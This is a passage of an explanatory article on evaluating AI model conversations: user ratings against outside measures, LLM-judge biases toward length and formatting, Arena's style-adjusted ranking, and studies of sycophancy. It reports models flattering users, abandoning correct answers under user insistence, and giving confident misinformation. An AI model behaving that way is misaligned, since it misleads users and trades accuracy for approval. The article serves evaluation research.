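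In an early study, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared users' ratings with outside measures. People worked with one of four language models, all older than ChatGPT. In one task, 350 people spent about half an hour on a crossword with a model's help. In another, 39 people corrected summaries the models had written, and 18 others judged a sample of the original summaries.

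| | Crossword help, rated by users (out of 5) | Crossword letters right | Summary help, rated by users (out of 5) | Summaries faithful to the article, judged by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% | 4.20 | 65% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% | 3.40 | 89% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% | 3.80 | 57% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% | 3.30 | 56% |

Crossword players were right about the best model overall, but they overestimated how consistently it helped. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, although its users got significantly more letters right on only one and did worse on another. TextBabbage came second for helpfulness and last for accuracy, though its shortfall against Davinci and Jumbo could be due to chance. Players found its answers much clearer than those of Davinci and Jumbo, but it wrongly told one player that the United States had won the 2018 World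 Cup. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken such confident, fluent misinformation for help.

For summaries, however, outsiders judged TextBabbage's the most faithful, while the people editing the summaries preferred TextDavinci's. TextBabbage had mostly copied. The average word in its summaries belonged to a copied passage of 16 words, compared with four or five for the other models. Copying keeps a summary faithful, but the editors changed these summaries more than any others. Both groups may have been right, since the outsiders were judging accuracy and the editors were judging how much work remained.

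#### More recent comparisons

In several newer studies, a language model plays either the judge or the user. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), people who had dealt with a robot rated their satisfaction at 3.29 out of 5, while GPT-3.5 rated the same interactions at 4.02. Across five models, the correlation with people's own satisfaction ranged from .18 to .65, and was higher for more capable models. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), simulated users rated the practical usefulness of their conversations at 1.997 out of 2, while human annotators rated it at 1.820. The language model gave higher ratings both as an outsider and as a user, so the gap may depend more on whether the rater is a model or a person than on whether the rater took part in the conversation.

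Agreement also depends on whether one compares single conversations or averages. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), human annotators' satisfaction scores on a five-point scale exactly matched the simulated user's in about 37% of cases. But in *UXBench Pro* (2026), ranking assistants by an outside model's scores gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often simulated users got their problem resolved (a rank correlation of .857). Disagreements about individual conversations can cancel out over many of them, but a user who has had only three conversations in each tone can't rely on that.

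Outside judges can't agree closely with users if they don't agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two people compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues and could choose either one or "about the same". They made the same choice 47.4% of the time. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

Even unanimous judges could be wrong about whether the assistant had completed the task. *GAUGE* (2026) compared people's ratings of conversations with a programmed check of task completion. Of 40 conversations that a panel of three people rated as satisfying, 23 had failed the check. In a separate set of human ratings, 12 of the 31 conversations rated as satisfying had failed. In both sets, satisfying conversations failed about as often as conversations overall. In *ToolTurns* (2026), models' scores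 for dialogue quality also correlated only weakly with how many tasks they completed (rank correlation .23).

Two studies used ratings from people. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) asked participants how confident they would feel following a chatbot's advice and how difficult they would find it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers that experts considered flawed, perhaps because an answer can be easy to follow and still have a flaw that only an expert would notice.

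*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations. An outside classifier had flagged some of these conversations as potentially disempowering, meaning that they could weaken users' control over their own beliefs or decisions. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, so users favoured what an outside judge had marked as a problem. However, few users may leave ratings, and those who do may not be typical.

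### Length, layout and confidence

Judges can be swayed by how an answer looks even when they don't know which model wrote it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding anything, and inserted the reworded list before the original. Of the three LLM judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 did so 24% of the time.

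These judges are old, but others have the same problem. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities helped LLM judges considerably but made no significant difference to crowd workers. *From Lists to Emojis* reports similar biases towards lists, bold text, links and emojis.

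Fatigue is one likely reason. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared answers to programming requests on seven qualities, from the point of view of an imagined user. Several said afterwards that they had skimmed the longest answers, which were still shorter than a whole conversation, and relied on rules of thumb.

Confidence can have the same effect as length. Surge AI criticises Arena with an example in which the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, 117 square inches compared with about 64. Surge AI sells data for training models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, and one example doesn't show how often this happens.

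### How Arena adjusts for style

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) describes how Arena's researchers tried to separate an answer's appearance from its content. "Style" here means the style of the answer, not the user's interaction style.

Arena's ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, chosen so that the strengths fit the votes as well as possible. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is

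P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance. The adjustment adds a term for each difference in style. For length, the difference is

*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The prediction becomes

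P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *gz*))

where *g* is the value of extra length to voters. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The software estimates all the strengths and style effects together. This is possible because the same model writes longer answers on some occasions than on others. If it wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the regression credits some of its wins to length. The remaining strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike.

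As an invented example, suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and its answers are always twice as long. Then *z* is 1/3, and *a* − *b* + *gz* must equal 0.405. If *g*, estimated from votes across all the models, is 0.9, length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.405. That leaves 0.105 for content, so A would win only about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the adjustment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

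However, explaining its reasoning can make a model's answer both longer and better, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out. The regression would then remove some real quality along with the bias. Similarly, if courtesy made a model write more in an experiment on tone, adjusting for length would correctly remove padding but would hide a real benefit if the extra text was useful. The regression can't distinguish these cases, so a person or a fact-checking program would have to examine the text.

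### A blind test for disappointed users

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within about a day. An anonymous developer then built a website, described by VentureBeat, that let people compare the two models blind. Visitors chose between two answers to the same prompt in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had favoured. Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5.

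This is weak evidence about users in general, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post the result. Someone who had complained loudly about GPT-5 might not want to post that they had picked it. Individual results were also unreliable. A person with no preference who votes ten times has only a 25% chance of splitting their votes evenly, so about three in four such people would be told that they "preferred" one of the models.

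The blinding also removed part of what people were complaining about. The developer told both models to give short, unformatted answers because they would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart. One user had complained about getting a single curt sentence instead of "a little paragraph with an exclamation point". With both models kept brief, the test can't show whether that user would still prefer the paragraph. In Surge AI's comparison of the two models, evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o.

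### Higher ratings for agreement

Warmth is partly a matter of taste, but telling users they are right when they aren't is a fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate this behavior. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

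Participants in all three experiments rated the flattering replies higher in quality, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. They became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Many described the AI that took their side as objective or fair.

One of the experiments also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person rated the reply's quality about 0.64 points higher, a smaller effect than the 0.90 points from agreement. Those who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

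The live experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint compared two extremes. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may therefore reflect dislike of being condemned rather than a taste for flattery. No one established who had been right in the real conflicts, so the chatbot that took the user's side may sometimes have been correct. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because they come with an outside verdict from the forum, though that verdict can also be wrong.

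#### Why blinding doesn't solve this

Participants in these experiments were blinded to the condition and didn't learn until afterwards that the researchers had chosen the AI's stance. They still rated the flattering replies higher, because they were reacting to the text itself.

The same can happen with interaction style. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a contract expires in March, and the model drops its correct answer, as models often do when a user flatly contradicts them. The user is pleased. An outsider who reads the whole conversation sees an assistant that listened and corrected itself, and one who reads only the final reply sees a clear explanation of why the contract expires in March. All three may rate the reply highly, even though the user's insistence made it wrong.

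Blinding keeps a judge's beliefs about the user's style from affecting the rating, but the judge still needs to know when the contract expires to catch this error. Zheng and colleagues found that a reference solution helped GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without the solution and in 3 of 20 with it.

Outsiders can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), four research assistants rated 160 conversations for flattery and agreement, and gave higher scores to those with a more sycophantic AI. But a judge asked only for an overall rating may notice the flattery and not mark it down, or even count it as good service.

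### What a judge of interaction style shouldn't see

A properly blinded test would replace the user's messages with a neutral statement of the task. The statement would include every fact the user had supplied, such as a nut allergy or the date on an invoice, because judges need those facts to tell a good answer from a bad one. It would leave out insults, thanks and bare insistence, and it would have to be the same for every style so that judges couldn't work out the style from the summary.

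Researchers would also have to remove the model's earlier replies, which often reveal how the user behaved. The final reply can reveal this too, if it begins "I'm sorry for the frustration". Deleting such phrases would protect the blinding but also change the output in ways that matter to users, because an apology takes time to read and some users value it. Judges could therefore score one version with the apology and another without it.

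These precautions would work for LLM judges as well as human ones, and the yes-or-no questions in *MultiChallenge* show that a judge sometimes needs very little information. Such questions suit requirements that a person can write down in advance. They would be less useful for deciding which of two condolence letters is better, because a panel of readers would have to compare the letters directly.

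No published study of whole conversations appears to have hidden the user's style from outside judges and compared their ratings with the user's own. In the motivation study by Nahum and colleagues, the blinded LLM judge scored only single requests, and no user rated the replies. Companies that collect thumbs-up ratings already have the users' ratings. They could show outside judges the final replies with neutral task statements, then check whether the gap between users' and judges' ratings is the same for polite and rude users. Because those users weren't randomly assigned a style, the comparison would show how their judgement differs from an outsider's, but not whether their style improved the replies. The message-rewriting experiment could test both.
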